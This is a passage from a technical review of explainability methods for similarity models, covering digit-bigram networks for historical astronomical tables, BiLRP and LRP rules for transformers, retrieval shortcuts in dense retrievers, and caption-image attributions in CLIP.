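The Sphaera corpus also contains thousands of pages of numerical tables. Historians want to know which books reprinted the same table, but printers used different typefaces and layouts and sometimes spread one table over several pages, so even experts need time to compare two tables. *Insightful analysis of historical sources at scales beyond human capabilities* gives the example of two tables of the Sun's declination, its angular distance from the celestial equator. Christophorus Clavius's table fills nine pages and Oronce Finé's fills one, because Clavius used much smaller steps. For one degree into the sign of Aries, Clavius gives 24 minutes of arc and Finé gives 23 minutes and 22 seconds. Clavius's value isn't Finé's rounded, so the two tables must come from separate calculations.

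Labelling a digit is much easier than judging whether two tables are similar. Eberle and colleagues therefore built a network that learns to find digits and then combines them by fixed rules into bigrams, or pairs of neighbouring digits. It works in five steps:

1. A small convolutional network produces ten maps of the page, one for each digit. The map $a_j$ has high values where digit $j$ appears. Training used a few hundred labelled digits and a similar number of patches from pages without tables.
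2. For each bigram $jk$, the network shifts the map for $k$ sideways and takes the smaller of the two values at each position, $\min\{a_j, \tau(a_k)\}$. The result is high only if both digits are present, so the minimum acts as a logical AND.
3. Because the spacing between digits varies, the network tries shifts of 8, 10 and 12 pixels and keeps the largest result. The maximum acts as an OR, since one fitting shift is enough.
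4. Adding up each bigram's map over the whole page gives 100 numbers, for the bigrams 00 to 99. These form the embedding.
5. The similarity score is the dot product of two such embeddings.

For example, suppose the map for "2" is 0.9 at some position, and the three shifted maps for "5" are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3 there. The minima are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3, and their maximum is 0.8, which is strong evidence for "25". The network can detect "25" even if no training page contained it, because it learned the two digits separately.

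The sum in step 4 discards each bigram's position. If "12" appears three times on one page and twice on another, it adds $3 \times 2 = 6$ to the score, assuming each occurrence has a strength of 1. The pair matrix then links every "12" on the first page to every "12" on the second. A link therefore indicates that both pages contain the same digits, which may not be in corresponding cells of the table.

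### What one pair of tables showed

To compare the bigram network with VGG-16, Eberle and colleagues chose two tables they had already confirmed were similar. The bigram network's links joined matching digits, including those at different places on the two pages. At layer 17, VGG-16 did not distinguish between different pairs of digits, and part of its score came from the table borders. They conclude from this single pair that the bigram network is clearly the better model for the task.

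The comparison is more informative about VGG-16 than about the bigram network. BiLRP links only parts that contribute to the same embedding entry, and each entry of the bigram network's embedding stands for one bigram by design. We would therefore expect links between matching digits as long as the digit detector works. The explanation mainly tested whether the detector responded to digits or to something else, such as letters and ruled lines.

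*Insightful analysis of historical sources at scales beyond human capabilities* compared training a later version of the detector only on digits with training it on patches without digits as well. Both models classified digits with 95–96% accuracy. But on fully annotated pages, almost 60% of the first model's activity fell outside the digits, compared with 9% for the second. Accuracy on cropped digits could not reveal this fault because the crops contained little besides digits.

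### Use on the whole corpus

Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2024), in *Historical insights at scale*, applied an improved network to 359 textbook editions printed between 1472 and 1650. Of roughly 76,000 pages, 9,793 contained numerical tables, which form about 48 million pairs. The new network also recognises isolated digits, and it counts separate detections instead of summing activity, which could give the same total for two clear bigrams as for four faint ones.

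This time the researchers also tested the model on labelled pages. They used 71 pages of one table, which gives the Sun's position in the zodiac for each day of the year. They gave each test page the label of its nearest training page and measured the purity of the resulting groups:

| Embedding | Purity |
|---|---|
| Bigram counts | 90% |
| Added bigram activity, as in 2020 | 81% |
| Counts of single digits | 78% |
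| VGG-16 | 64% |

The result supports the earlier choice of the bigram network over VGG-16. However, the VGG-16 embedding in this test came from the last convolutional block, averaged or summed over the page, rather than from layer 17, which had done better on faces and slightly better on illustrations. VGG-16 may therefore be able to score above 64%.

The researchers used the bigram counts to sort the pages into 1,500 clusters, which they followed over time. The variety of densely printed tables fell sharply in the early 1550s. The researchers traced the drop to five editions of a single work by Finé, and it disappeared when they removed those editions. The drop appeared with 500 or more clusters, but not with 100.

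The clusters also helped historians find tables to read closely. One group of tables divided the Earth into climate zones by the length of the longest day. Ancient geographers had used seven zones, and a newer scheme had 24. The newer table spread mainly in books that also printed the old one. The historians also found a version with nine zones, which extended the old scheme just far enough north to include Wittenberg.

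Pairwise explanations helped reveal a difference that did not show up in the similarity scores. The zodiac table has one version for the 16th century and another for antiquity, when the Sun reached each position on a different date. Both versions contain the same numbers, so the model treats them as the same table. Links between occurrences of "30" showed that the columns of positions had shifted by a fixed number of days between the versions.

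### How many pairs, and which ones

The explanation for a single pair can reveal a fault but not how common it is. A model that relied on table borders in 95% of pairs would still produce an explanation without that fault for one pair in 20. If 30 pairs drawn independently at random show no fault, we can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about 10% of pairs. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 pairs without the fault.

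The pair of tables that Eberle and colleagues explained also had the same content, so a high score was correct for both models. Finding out whether borders alone can produce a high score requires tables with different numbers. A small set of pairs should cover all four combinations:

| | Same layout | Different layout |
|---|---|---|
| Same numbers | Should score high | Tests whether the model finds the numbers |
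| Different numbers | Tests whether layout alone raises the score | Should score low |

For a search model, it makes sense to explain each query paired with its nearest neighbour, as Eberle and colleagues did for faces and illustrations, because those pairs determine what the user sees. When comparing two models, it also helps to include queries for which they return different neighbours. The pairs should come from many printers and layouts. Thirty pairs that all share one page provide much less evidence than 30 separate pairs.

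The BiLRP settings should also be as similar as possible for both models, because a larger $\gamma$ alone can remove negative links. A new collection needs a new set of pairs. *Insightful analysis of historical sources at scales beyond human capabilities* warns that unfamiliar typefaces could weaken the digit detector and a different distribution of numbers could make the bigram counts less useful for telling tables apart.

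## Explaining similarity between texts

Two sentences of 15 tokens each form only 225 pairs, compared with 65,536 for two photographs divided into 256 patches each, so a reader can inspect every cell of the sentences' attribution matrix and identify the two words it relates. Computing the matrix is harder, because most text encoders are transformers, and the LRP rules for convolutions and ReLUs fail in three of a transformer's components.

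With suitable rules, BiLRP works as it does for images. Adding up the relevance within each token's vector gives a token-by-token pair matrix.

### LRP rules for transformers

The components that need new rules are attention, layer normalisation and the GELU activation function. An attention head replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of token vectors:

$$y_j = \sum_i p_{ij}\,x_i$$

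The head computes the weights $p_{ij}$ from the tokens themselves, so both the weights and the token values they multiply depend on the input. If a weight grew in proportion to its token's value, their product would grow with the square of that value, and Gradient × Input would return twice the output. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) derive the error for the general case in *XAI for Transformers*. It depends on the covariance between the token vectors and the matching scores behind the weights, which is rarely zero, so some heads get too much or too little credit. They correct this by treating the weights as constants, which makes the head a linear layer that an ordinary LRP rule can handle.

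Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Here Gradient × Input retains only this fraction of the relevance:

$$\frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 0.00001$, about one part in 100,000 survives. The cause is the same as for the cosine: doubling the input leaves the output unchanged, so the contributions have to cancel.

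Ali and colleagues therefore treat the denominator as a constant too. For example, the vector (3, 1) has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so it normalizes to (1, −1). With the denominator fixed, the two inputs contribute 1.5 and −0.5 to the first output, which add up to 1. If the denominator is differentiated as well, both contributions are zero.

GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, multiplies its input $z$ by $\Phi(z)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. At $z = 1$ the output is 0.84 but the slope is 1.08, so Gradient × Input returns 1.08. A proportional rule holds $\Phi(z)$ constant and returns 0.84. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes the same rule as passing each neuron's relevance through the activation unchanged. The paper notes that early versions of LRP for transformers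 left out this step, so it is worth checking which version a software package contains.

BiLRP needs no special LRP package. In PyTorch, `detach()` makes a value count as a constant when derivatives are computed. Detaching the attention weights, the normalisation denominators and $\Phi(z)$ leaves the model's scores unchanged. Hessian × Product on the modified network then gives the BiLRP matrix.

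Vasileiou and Eberle checked whether relevance was conserved on 300 sentence pairs, using a BERT encoder trained with the Sentence-BERT (SBERT) method. The total relevance had no clear relation to the sum of the embedding's entries until they applied the new rules, which made the relation linear. Setting the biases to zero for the test removed the remaining gap. Arras and colleagues recommend the same check for any LRP implementation.

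Treating the attention weights as constants leaves out of the explanation why a token attended to one word and not another. If "not" changes which words "good" attends to but passes on none of its own vector, it gets no relevance, however much it changed the score. A newer variant, AttnLRP, gives half of the relevance to the weights and passes it back to the tokens that determined them.

It isn't clear that AttnLRP is better than treating attention weights as constants. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) compared the two rules on BERT classifiers for film reviews by checking how well each matched the effect of removing each token. Treating the weights as constants matched better, mainly because of the middle and late layers, although AttnLRP had done better in earlier insertion and deletion tests.

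You et al. also show that the relevance scores from AttnLRP can depend on the order of multiplication. For the product of 2, 3 and 4, computing $2 \times 3$ first gives the factors relevance 6, 6 and 12, while computing $3 \times 4$ first gives 12, 6 and 6. Their experiments concern heatmaps for a single input. For a pair matrix, one can compute both versions and put more trust in the links that appear in both.

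### Pooling, special tokens and word pieces

BERT adds a start token and a separator token to every sentence. CLS pooling uses only the start token's final vector as the embedding, while mean pooling averages the vectors of all tokens. Weighted pooling averages them using a weight that the model computes for each token.

Pooling determines the form of a matrix at the last layer. With CLS pooling, the matrix has a single non-zero cell, which links the two start tokens. With mean pooling, it contains the dot products between all token vectors, divided by the number of token pairs. With weighted pooling, each dot product is multiplied by the weights of its two tokens. One can compare encoders with different pooling only at earlier layers.

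Special tokens can account for much of the score. In BERT with mean pooling, Vasileiou and Eberle found that the strongest interaction was between the two separator tokens. Every sentence has a separator, so this interaction can also raise the score of unrelated sentences. It was much weaker in SBERT, which suggests that training on similarity reduces the effect. Deleting these tokens from the displayed matrix would hide the effect, so it's better to keep them or report their total contribution.

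Tokenizers also split rare words into pieces. Adding up the cells for each pair of words preserves the total. Möller and colleagues averaged them instead in their analysis of word classes, which understates the links of words with many pieces. For example, if three pieces of a word each have a link of 0.1 to a word in the other sentence, the sum is 0.3 but the average is 0.1.

### Reading one sentence pair

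Consider a made-up example in which an encoder gives "Aspirin helps" and "Aspirin never helps" a cosine of 0.90. After merging word pieces and combining the start and separator tokens, the BiLRP matrix is:

| | aspirin | never | helps | special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **aspirin** | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| **helps** | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| **special tokens** | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

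The cells sum to 0.86, so biases probably account for the missing 0.04. The two exact word matches contribute 0.64, about three-quarters of the total. Another 0.11 comes from the special tokens matching each other. Replacing one sentence with an unrelated one would show how much of that 0.11 appears for any pair of sentences.

The only negative cell links "helps" with "never", so the encoder responds to the negation. But the response is small next to the two word matches, and the score is high even though the sentences contradict each other. A search engine using this encoder could rank the contradiction above a paraphrase such as "This painkiller is effective", which shares no words with "Aspirin helps".

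The −0.09 doesn't mean that deleting "never" would raise the score by 0.09, because "never" may also have changed the vector for "helps" or the attention weights, which the rules hold constant. Comparing the original score with those for "Aspirin often helps" and the paraphrase would show how much the negation affects the score.

### Which words sentence encoders matched

Vasileiou and Eberle applied BiLRP to several encoders that are now mainly of historical interest. They worked most with STSb, which contains sentence pairs from image captions, news headlines and forums, with human similarity ratings. SICK is a similar collection, and BIOSSES contains 100 pairs of biomedical sentences rated by five experts. The rank correlations between the models' scores and the human ratings, multiplied by 100, were:

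| Collection | BERT, CLS pooling | BERT, mean pooling | Multilingual BERT, mean pooling | SGPT, mean pooling | SBERT, mean pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STSb | 20.3 | 47.3 | 55.2 | 76.9 | 84.7 |
| SICK | 42.4 | 58.2 | 56.3 | 73.4 | 78.4 |
| BIOSSES | 63.7 | 54.6 | 55.6 | 69.6 | 66.7 |

BERT and multilingual BERT had no training on similarity. SGPT is a GPT-style model with 125 million parameters. The SBERT model had been fine-tuned on STSb's training data, which probably explains part of its lead on that dataset. Mean pooling helped BERT on STSb and SICK but not on BIOSSES.

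Vasileiou and Eberle labelled each word's part of speech in all 1,379 STSb test pairs and added up the relevance for each combination of parts of speech. In SBERT, noun–noun, noun–separator and noun–verb combinations had the largest totals, while verb–verb and noun–adjective had smaller ones. BERT with CLS pooling had the same top three despite its much lower accuracy, so a plausible ranking of these combinations is not evidence of a good encoder.

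Total relevance also favours common words, because they form more pairs. If two sentences each contain four nouns and one adjective, they have 16 noun–noun pairs but only one adjective–adjective pair. When the researchers averaged relevance per pair instead, rare combinations stood out, such as "yes" with "yes" and "no" with "no" in SBERT.

**Multilingual similarity.** They then used machine translations of STSb to compare languages. When both sentences were in the same language (English, German, Russian or Chinese), the correlations were between 47.3 and 58.5. When one sentence was in English and the other in another language, multilingual BERT's correlations fell to between 24.8 and 35.5.

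Noun–noun and verb–verb links had less relevance in English–German pairs than in English pairs, which suggests that the model often failed to match a word with its translation. In one German pair, the two occurrences of the article "eine" contributed more than the verb "frisst" ("eats"). Vasileiou and Eberle suggest that this reflects the role of German determiners, which can also express quantity. But the model may simply be matching identical tokens.

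In other pairs, such matching leads to wrong scores. Multilingual BERT linked "two" with "three", although the different numbers changed the meaning. It also scored some pairs too high because of related words, such as "train" with "waiting" and "clothing" with "shirt".

**Biomedical retrieval.** On BIOSSES, BERT, SBERT and SGPT were all accurate for pairs that experts rated as similar but much less accurate for dissimilar pairs. The researchers listed the five strongest links in the quarter of pairs with the highest predicted similarity and in the quarter with the lowest. SBERT's list for the high-scoring pairs included "leukemia" with "leukemia" and "cancer" with "cancer", while its list for the low-scoring pairs still included "tumors" with "tumors" and "research" with "research". Two papers on cancer share such words even when their findings have nothing in common, so matching those words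 can't separate similar pairs from dissimilar ones.

SGPT's strongest links more often involved names of gene-regulating molecules, such as "miR-223" with "regulates". Vasileiou and Eberle conclude that SGPT is better at matching the vocabulary that matters for the task. The evidence is weak. Each list comes from about 25 pairs, and SGPT's list also contains "regulated" with "of". SGPT led SBERT by 2.9 points, but a correlation of this size from 100 pairs has a standard error of about 5 points. Vasileiou and Eberle also list no GELU rule for SGPT, and in their STSb perturbation test, BiLRP's advantage over Hessian × Product was much smaller for SGPT than for BERT.

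### How many links a score depends on

Möller and colleagues used integrated Jacobians to measure how many token pairs are needed to account for a similarity score. For 1,000 STSb test pairs, they ranked the token-pair attributions by absolute size and added them up in that order. The top 5% accounted for 77% of the score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. Since some attributions are negative, the largest few can add up to far more than the score or to less than zero. They needed 78% of the attributions to bring the standard deviation below 5 points, and 92% to bring it below 2.

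A picture that shows only the strongest links can therefore misrepresent a sentence pair. Nouns and verbs were the most prominent in those links, as in the BiLRP study. Opitz and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Dmitry Nikolaev and Sebastian Padó that supports this without using an attribution method. Nikolaev and Padó used sentences with controlled structures and found that shared nouns for the participants raised similarity more than a shared predicate did.

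Encoders can handle some negations. In an example about coffee from Möller and colleagues, the encoder linked "not" and "good" in one sentence with "bad" in the other and gave the pair a score of 0.82. But one example is weak evidence about negation in general. Opitz and colleagues report a 2024 test in which retrieval models had to rank documents that differed only by a negation. Most did no better than random ranking, and some did worse.

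The effect of word order is harder to read from a pair matrix. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same words, so we expect strong links between the matching words whether or not the encoder distinguishes the biter from the bitten. Comparing similarity scores is more useful. If the second sentence scores almost as high against the first as an exact copy does, word order had little effect.

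### Models with pairwise scores by design

Some retrieval models produce a pair matrix as part of computing the score. ColBERT, which Omar Khattab and Matei Zaharia introduced in 2020, keeps one vector for each token instead of one for the whole text. For each query token, it finds the most similar document token and adds up the results:

$$y(x,x') = \sum_{t \in x}\ \max_{t' \in x'}\ \langle q_t, c_{t'} \rangle$$

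where $q_t$ and $c_{t'}$ are the final vectors of a query token and a document token. Retrieval researchers call this late interaction, because the tokens of the two texts meet only after encoding.

Suppose the query is "cheap flights" and the document is "inexpensive air travel". The dot products with the three document words, in order, are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 for "cheap" and 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5 for "flights". The score is the sum of each query word's largest dot product, $0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4$. The explanation links "cheap" to "inexpensive" and "flights" to "air". The values of these links add up to the score exactly, and computing them requires no backward passes.

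These links can still mislead. "Flights" matched "travel" almost as well as "air", so removing "air" could lower the score by only 0.1. Opitz and colleagues also warn that the final vectors contain information from surrounding words. BiLRP and integrated Jacobians can reduce this problem by tracing the score back to earlier layers.

Opitz and colleagues divide explainable text similarity into three families:

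| Family | Example | Explanation | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space-shaping | S3BERT | A similarity for each aspect of meaning | Someone has to define the aspects and train the model |
| Set-based | ColBERT | Links between final token vectors | The vectors mix information from several words |
| Attribution-based | BiLRP, integrated Jacobians | Links between input tokens or earlier vectors | Many backward passes, and no guarantee of faithfulness |

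S3BERT reserves parts of the embedding for aspects such as negation, quantity and who did what. It gives "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing" a similarity of 0.76. The shared concepts raise the score, and the different quantities lower it. This explanation is easier to understand than an attribution that links "two" to "three", but it only works for aspects defined beforehand. For an existing search index with one vector per document, attribution is the most practical choice because it doesn't require a new model.

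### Shortcuts in document retrieval

In document search, a pairwise explanation can show that a retriever matches the topic of a question but misses the answer. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) first examined 60 retrieval failures using DecompX, which splits an encoder's embedding into one vector per input token. For each failure, they computed a matrix of dot products between the query's token vectors and the document's. In one case, "esteban gomez" in the query failed to match the spelling "estevao gomes" in the document. Other matrices showed strong links to names near the start of a document and weak links to the answer.

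They then tested these suspicions on 250 queries for each shortcut. The queries came from a collection of Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked facts and the sentences that supported them. For each query, the researchers built two documents that differed mainly in one property:

- **Position:** Retrievers gave higher scores when the sentence with the answer came first.
- **Literal matching:** They preferred the exact name used in the query to another name for the same thing, such as "US" to "United States".
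- **Length:** They preferred the answer sentence alone to the same sentence followed by other text.
- **Repetition:** They gave higher scores to documents that repeated the name in the query.

The literal-matching effect was large. For Dragon+, one of the strongest retrievers in the study, the paired t-statistic was 16.62 when the query used the short name. With 250 pairs, the average score difference was therefore slightly more than one standard deviation of the differences.

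Averaging helps explain why embedding models score short documents higher. Suppose a short document contains only the answer sentence, whose vector (1, 0) matches the query exactly. Adding three unrelated sentences, each with the vector (0, 1), changes the mean to (0.25, 0.75) and lowers the cosine with the query from 1 to 0.32. The pair matrix shows no links between the unrelated sentences and the query, so their effect is visible only when the longer document is compared with the short one.

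In the hardest test, a short document repeated the name from the query but didn't contain the answer. The competing document contained the answer in the middle of eight unrelated sentences. Eight retrievers ranked the document with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 8.0% of cases. The figure for ColBERTv2, a later version of ColBERT, was 7.6%, so having visible links did not make it reliable. The documents were designed to combine several shortcuts, and the failure rate in ordinary searches is likely to be much lower.

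The shortcuts can also mislead a language model that answers from the retrieved documents. Fayyaz and colleagues added a false answer to the short documents, and the retrievers scored these documents higher than the correct ones every time. When GPT-4o models were given such documents, their accuracy was 34% lower than with no document.

Many current embedding models start from large language models with billions of parameters, and findings about BERT may not apply to them. But size alone doesn't remove the shortcuts. The best result in the hardest test was 8.0% (20 of 250 cases), from ReasonIR-8B, a retriever based on a large language model. Fayyaz and colleagues also cite a 2024 study that found a preference for early text in RepLLaMA, another such retriever.

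The LRP rules extend to these models with few changes. Many use RMSNorm, a simpler form of layer normalisation, and the rules can treat its denominator as a constant too. Some take the last token's vector as the embedding, which makes the last-layer matrix as uninformative as it is with CLS pooling. The main obstacle is the amount of computation. An embedding with 4,096 entries needs 8,192 backward passes for each pair of texts, more than five times as many as SBERT, and each pass goes through a much larger network.

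## Explaining similarity between images and captions

A caption and a photograph have no words in common, so CLIP can't score them by matching identical tokens, as BERT often did with sentences. It has to connect words with visual features. CLIP trains only on matching captions to images, with no labels showing where things are in the picture. Pairwise attributions show how much it still learned about grounding, which means linking phrases to the image regions they describe.

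### Reading a caption-image attribution

Integrated Jacobians gives one value for each pair of caption token and image patch. The image encoder ViT-B/16 cuts a picture into 14 by 14 patches, so a 10-token caption produces 1,960 values. Moeller and colleagues treat these as a stack of maps, one per token. Adding the maps for a phrase's tokens gives the phrase's heatmap, and adding each token's values inside a region shows which words the region matched. Both views use the same values, so switching between them takes no further passes through the model.

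Take a made-up photograph of a cat next to a lamp, with a score of 0.30. After summing over phrases and regions, the values might be:

| | Cat | Lamp | Rest of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"a cat"** | 0.12 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| **"beside"** | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **"a lamp"** | −0.01 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| **start and end tokens** | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The phrase "a lamp" matched the lamp. A heatmap for the whole caption would not show this, because the lamp's column sums to only 0.06, compared with 0.10 for the rest of the image. The last row matters because CLIP takes a caption's embedding from the end token, which may already contain part of the words' meaning at a late layer.

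Sums also favour large regions. A box of 60 patches with a total of 0.12 scores higher than a box of 4 patches with a total of 0.08, even though its average per patch is a tenth as large, so it helps to report the average as well.

FIxLIP's output takes a little more care to read because it includes the effects of individual words and patches. In one photograph from Baniecki and colleagues, a small elephant stands near a white bird. The words "white" and "bird" have positive links to the patch that shows the bird, but the value for "bird" alone is negative. CLIP matched the words to the bird, yet removing "bird" might still raise the score. Colour scales can also mislead. When the image and the caption have separate scales, the bird's patch and the word "elephant" both appear in the strongest colour, although "elephant" has a larger effect.

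### Grounding across models and datasets

The Point Game Accuracy of 79.0% on COCO for OpenAI's ViT-B/16 isn't peculiar to transformers, since OpenAI's convolutional version, RN50, reached 76.9%.

Moeller and colleagues also tested ViT-B/16 models from OpenCLIP, an open-source reimplementation, trained on various public datasets. They then fine-tuned each model for five epochs on captions from the same collection as the test images. The fine-tuning used CLIP's usual contrastive objective and no boxes. The accuracies in per cent were:

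| Original training | COCO | COCO, fine-tuned | Flickr30k | Flickr30k, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 79.0 | 82.9 | 72.1 | 79.0 |
| LAION | 63.3 | 83.2 | 52.0 | 61.8 |
| CommonPool | 58.8 | 67.1 | 53.0 | 56.2 |
| DataComp | 56.0 | 75.1 | 48.9 | 56.0 |
| DFN | 54.3 | 74.6 | 43.3 | 58.3 |
| MetaCLIP | 52.3 | 77.1 | 46.4 | 57.2 |

Fine-tuning improved every model. On COCO, it raised the LAION model from 16 points behind OpenAI's to level with it. Moeller and colleagues infer that CLIP models need explicit exposure to some kinds of object to ground them well. Another possibility is that the models could already recognize the objects and fine-tuning adapted them to the style of caption. COCO captions tend to mention several ordinary things in a scene, whereas web text often names only the main subject. Fine-tuning a model on COCO and testing it on Flickr30k images, and the reverse,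 would help separate the two explanations.

Better classification doesn't guarantee better grounding. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* lists an ImageNet accuracy of 73.5% for a DataComp-trained ViT-B/16 and 68.6% for OpenAI's, but OpenAI's model does better on COCO localisation. Some of the localisation gap could also come from the explanation method, because a black image may be a more neutral reference for one model than for the other. Computing each model's reference scores would show whether it is.

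The averages hide large differences between objects. In the LAION model, average Point Game Energy, the share of positive attribution inside the box, ranged from 0.92 for sheep to 0.07 for snowboards. Bears and elephants were also near the top, and mobile phones and baseball bats near the bottom.

Box size probably explains part of this range. If a sheep's box covers half the picture and a snowboard's covers 2%, attribution spread evenly over the picture would give 0.50 for the sheep and 0.02 for the snowboard. Box size can't explain the changes after fine-tuning, since the boxes stayed the same. Horses, benches, giraffes, aeroplanes and clocks improved most. In one photograph, the attribution between a surfboard and its name was negative in the original model, while the fine-tuned model clearly located the surfboard.

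### Negative links between mismatched objects

Moeller and colleagues took COCO pictures with at least two kinds of object, each appearing once. The attribution between an object's name and its own bounding box was positive in 97.1% of cases. The attribution between the name and the other object's box was negative in 65.6% of cases, and in 70.1% after fine-tuning on COCO. They conclude that mismatches can lower CLIP's similarity score, just as matches can raise it.

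The 97.1% is a weaker result than it looks, because a box can have a positive sum even when the strongest patch lies outside it. The cross-attributions are harder to interpret because boxes often overlap, as with a rider and a horse, and patches that belong to both objects raise the sum.

A negative value is also relative to the black reference image, so plain grass might produce one too. If "dog" has a value of −0.02 with both a frisbee and a patch of grass of the same size, the negative value isn't specific to the frisbee. Comparing each box with background regions of the same size would show whether CLIP responds to the wrong object in particular or to anything that isn't a dog.

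Hard-negative captions, which name a plausible but absent object, provide better evidence because they change the text. Attribution to the original region fell in 95.2% of COCO cases and 74.1% of HNC cases. With only 100 pairs, the true COCO rate could be anywhere from roughly 89% to 98%. The lower rate on HNC fits the weaker grounding on that dataset, where OpenAI's ViT-B/16 had a Point Game Accuracy of 65.0%, 14 points below its result on COCO.

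### Shortcut or useful context

About half of Moeller and colleagues' failures, the cases with an energy below 0.2, came from scenes whose objects usually occur together. They sorted the rest into four groups:

- attributions that spill slightly over the edge of the box
- objects that are covered or only partly visible
- objects that the model misidentified
- difficult or unusual scenes.

Only a small fraction of cases were real misidentifications. Those involving familiar scenes are harder to judge. When CLIP links "baseball bat" to the batter and the field, it relies on the fact that they usually appear together in photographs. This can be a sensible way to recognise a thin, blurred bat, but it is a shortcut if a search for pictures of bats returns empty baseball fields.

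Two results from Agarwal and colleagues on CLIP's ViT-B/16 seem to conflict. They used their heatmaps to classify the model's errors on ImageNet, and attributed only 9.1% to the background and 46.6% to confusion between similar classes, such as two species of ape. Yet when they used an image-editing model to place objects from each of 33 classes in 20 new settings, accuracy fell by an average of 23.78 points. It hardly changed for a few classes but fell by more than 50 points for others.

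The results are compatible, because an error count leaves out the cases in which context helped. For example, CLIP correctly identified a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, from the water around it, so that image was not counted as an error. In ordinary photographs the background usually matches the object, so CLIP's dependence on the background shows only when they don't match. The size of the drop is less certain, since the editing may have altered the objects too. Regenerating each object's usual background with the same software would measure that effect.

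The attributions leave another explanation open, because Moeller and colleagues computed them at a late hidden layer, where the vector at a patch of grass may already contain information about the bat. Painting out the bat and recomputing the matrix would distinguish the two explanations. The link to the grass would remain if the model relies on context and disappear if the information came from the bat.

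### Comparing CLIP with SigLIP-2

Baniecki and colleagues also ran their test with grids of four photographs on FIxLIP's explanations of Google's SigLIP and its successor, SigLIP-2. A higher score means that the explanation separates the objects better.

| Image encoder | Model | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
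| | SigLIP-2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| | SigLIP | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| | SigLIP-2 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| ViT-L/16 | SigLIP | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| | SigLIP-2 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The comparison at ViT-B/32 favours SigLIP-2 simply because of image size. CLIP takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, which it splits into 7 by 7 patches, so patches in the middle row and column straddle neighbouring photographs. SigLIP-2 takes images of 256 by 256 pixels, and its 8 by 8 patches divide evenly among the four photographs. At ViT-B/16, where both models have 14 by 14 patches, SigLIP-2 still leads by 5 to 7 points.

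That lead is fairly good evidence of cleaner matching, though only for ten object classes. Baniecki and colleagues left out goldfish and iPods for the SigLIP models because their tokenizer splits those names into several tokens. SigLIP-2 does no better than SigLIP in the larger ViT-L/16. Larger encoders generally scored lower, and Baniecki and colleagues take this to mean that they are harder to explain faithfully, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a large encoder confuses its objects.

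### Words printed in the image

In Baniecki and colleagues' example, the word "doll" was linked to an image patch that reads "dollar". The caption suited the picture, so the high score alone would have raised no suspicion. The link suggests that CLIP matched the words by their spelling, which is plausible because it learns to read text during training. If so, replacing "doll" with "puppet" in the caption should remove the link to the printed text but keep any link to the doll itself.

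In a photograph of a clock and a town sign, a patch with the letters "T" and part of "O" had strong links to the caption's word "town" and to another patch of the same printed word. Baniecki and colleagues suggest that all three parts may interact. CLIP may need both patches to recognize the word, and the effect of recognizing it can't be attributed to either patch alone. These are single pictures chosen for interest, so they don't show how often CLIP matches captions this way.

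### Predicting where people look

The gaze study of August 2026 used caption-image attributions to model human behaviour. It took its materials from a 1999 experiment by Gerry Altmann and Yuki Kamide, who tracked people's eyes as they looked at a scene and listened to a sentence. When people heard "the boy will eat", they looked at the cake before they heard the word "cake". "The boy will move" didn't single out the cake, because the scene also contained other things a boy could move.

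The researchers used all 18 scenes. Each shows a person and four objects, and is paired with two verbs, one that fits only the target object and one that fits all four. For each of four CLIP models, they computed integrated Jacobians for the full sentence and added up the maps word by word. They set negative values to zero and scaled the rest to sum to one. As the predicted preference, they used the target's value minus the average value of the other objects.

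Before the object's name, the restrictive verb increased the target's lead by 0.267 ($p < 0.001$), or about a quarter of the total attribution. At the name, the difference between the verbs was only 0.033 and not significant. This drop of 0.235 was significant when the four models were pooled ($p = 0.005$), but in only one model on its own. A baseline that used only the text encoder showed a weak trend that wasn't significant. The models thus reproduced the pattern in the 1999 results, though the study didn't fit them to individual eye movements.

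The paper cautions that CLIP may have learned from captions that "eat" goes with cake, without predicting anything from the sentence as a whole. Either way, a strong link between a word and a region doesn't mean that the word names what is there, which matters for grounding.

The attribution to "eat" could also depend on "cake", even though CLIP's text encoder reads from left to right and the vector at "eat" can't contain information about later words. The attribution measures how that vector affects the embedding of the whole caption, and this effect can depend on the words after "eat". Repeating the analysis with the caption cut off after the verb would rule this out.

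The result also depended on how the researchers processed the attributions. Raw values showed no effect in any model, which they take as a sign that negative attributions are unreliable or at least uninformative for this task. But the effect appeared in three of the four models when they shifted all the values so that the lowest became zero. Adding the same constant to every object's value can't change the target's lead, so this version must have included another step, probably rescaling. The raw values may have failed because their size varied from scene to scene, in which case the finding is weak evidence about whether negative links are real.

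### Medical images

Medical captions are hard to explain token by token because tokenizers split technical terms. BiomedCLIP, a CLIP-style model trained on biomedical images and captions, splits "saddle embolus" (a clot lodged where an artery forks) into "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us". Masking only "dle" makes the caption meaningless.

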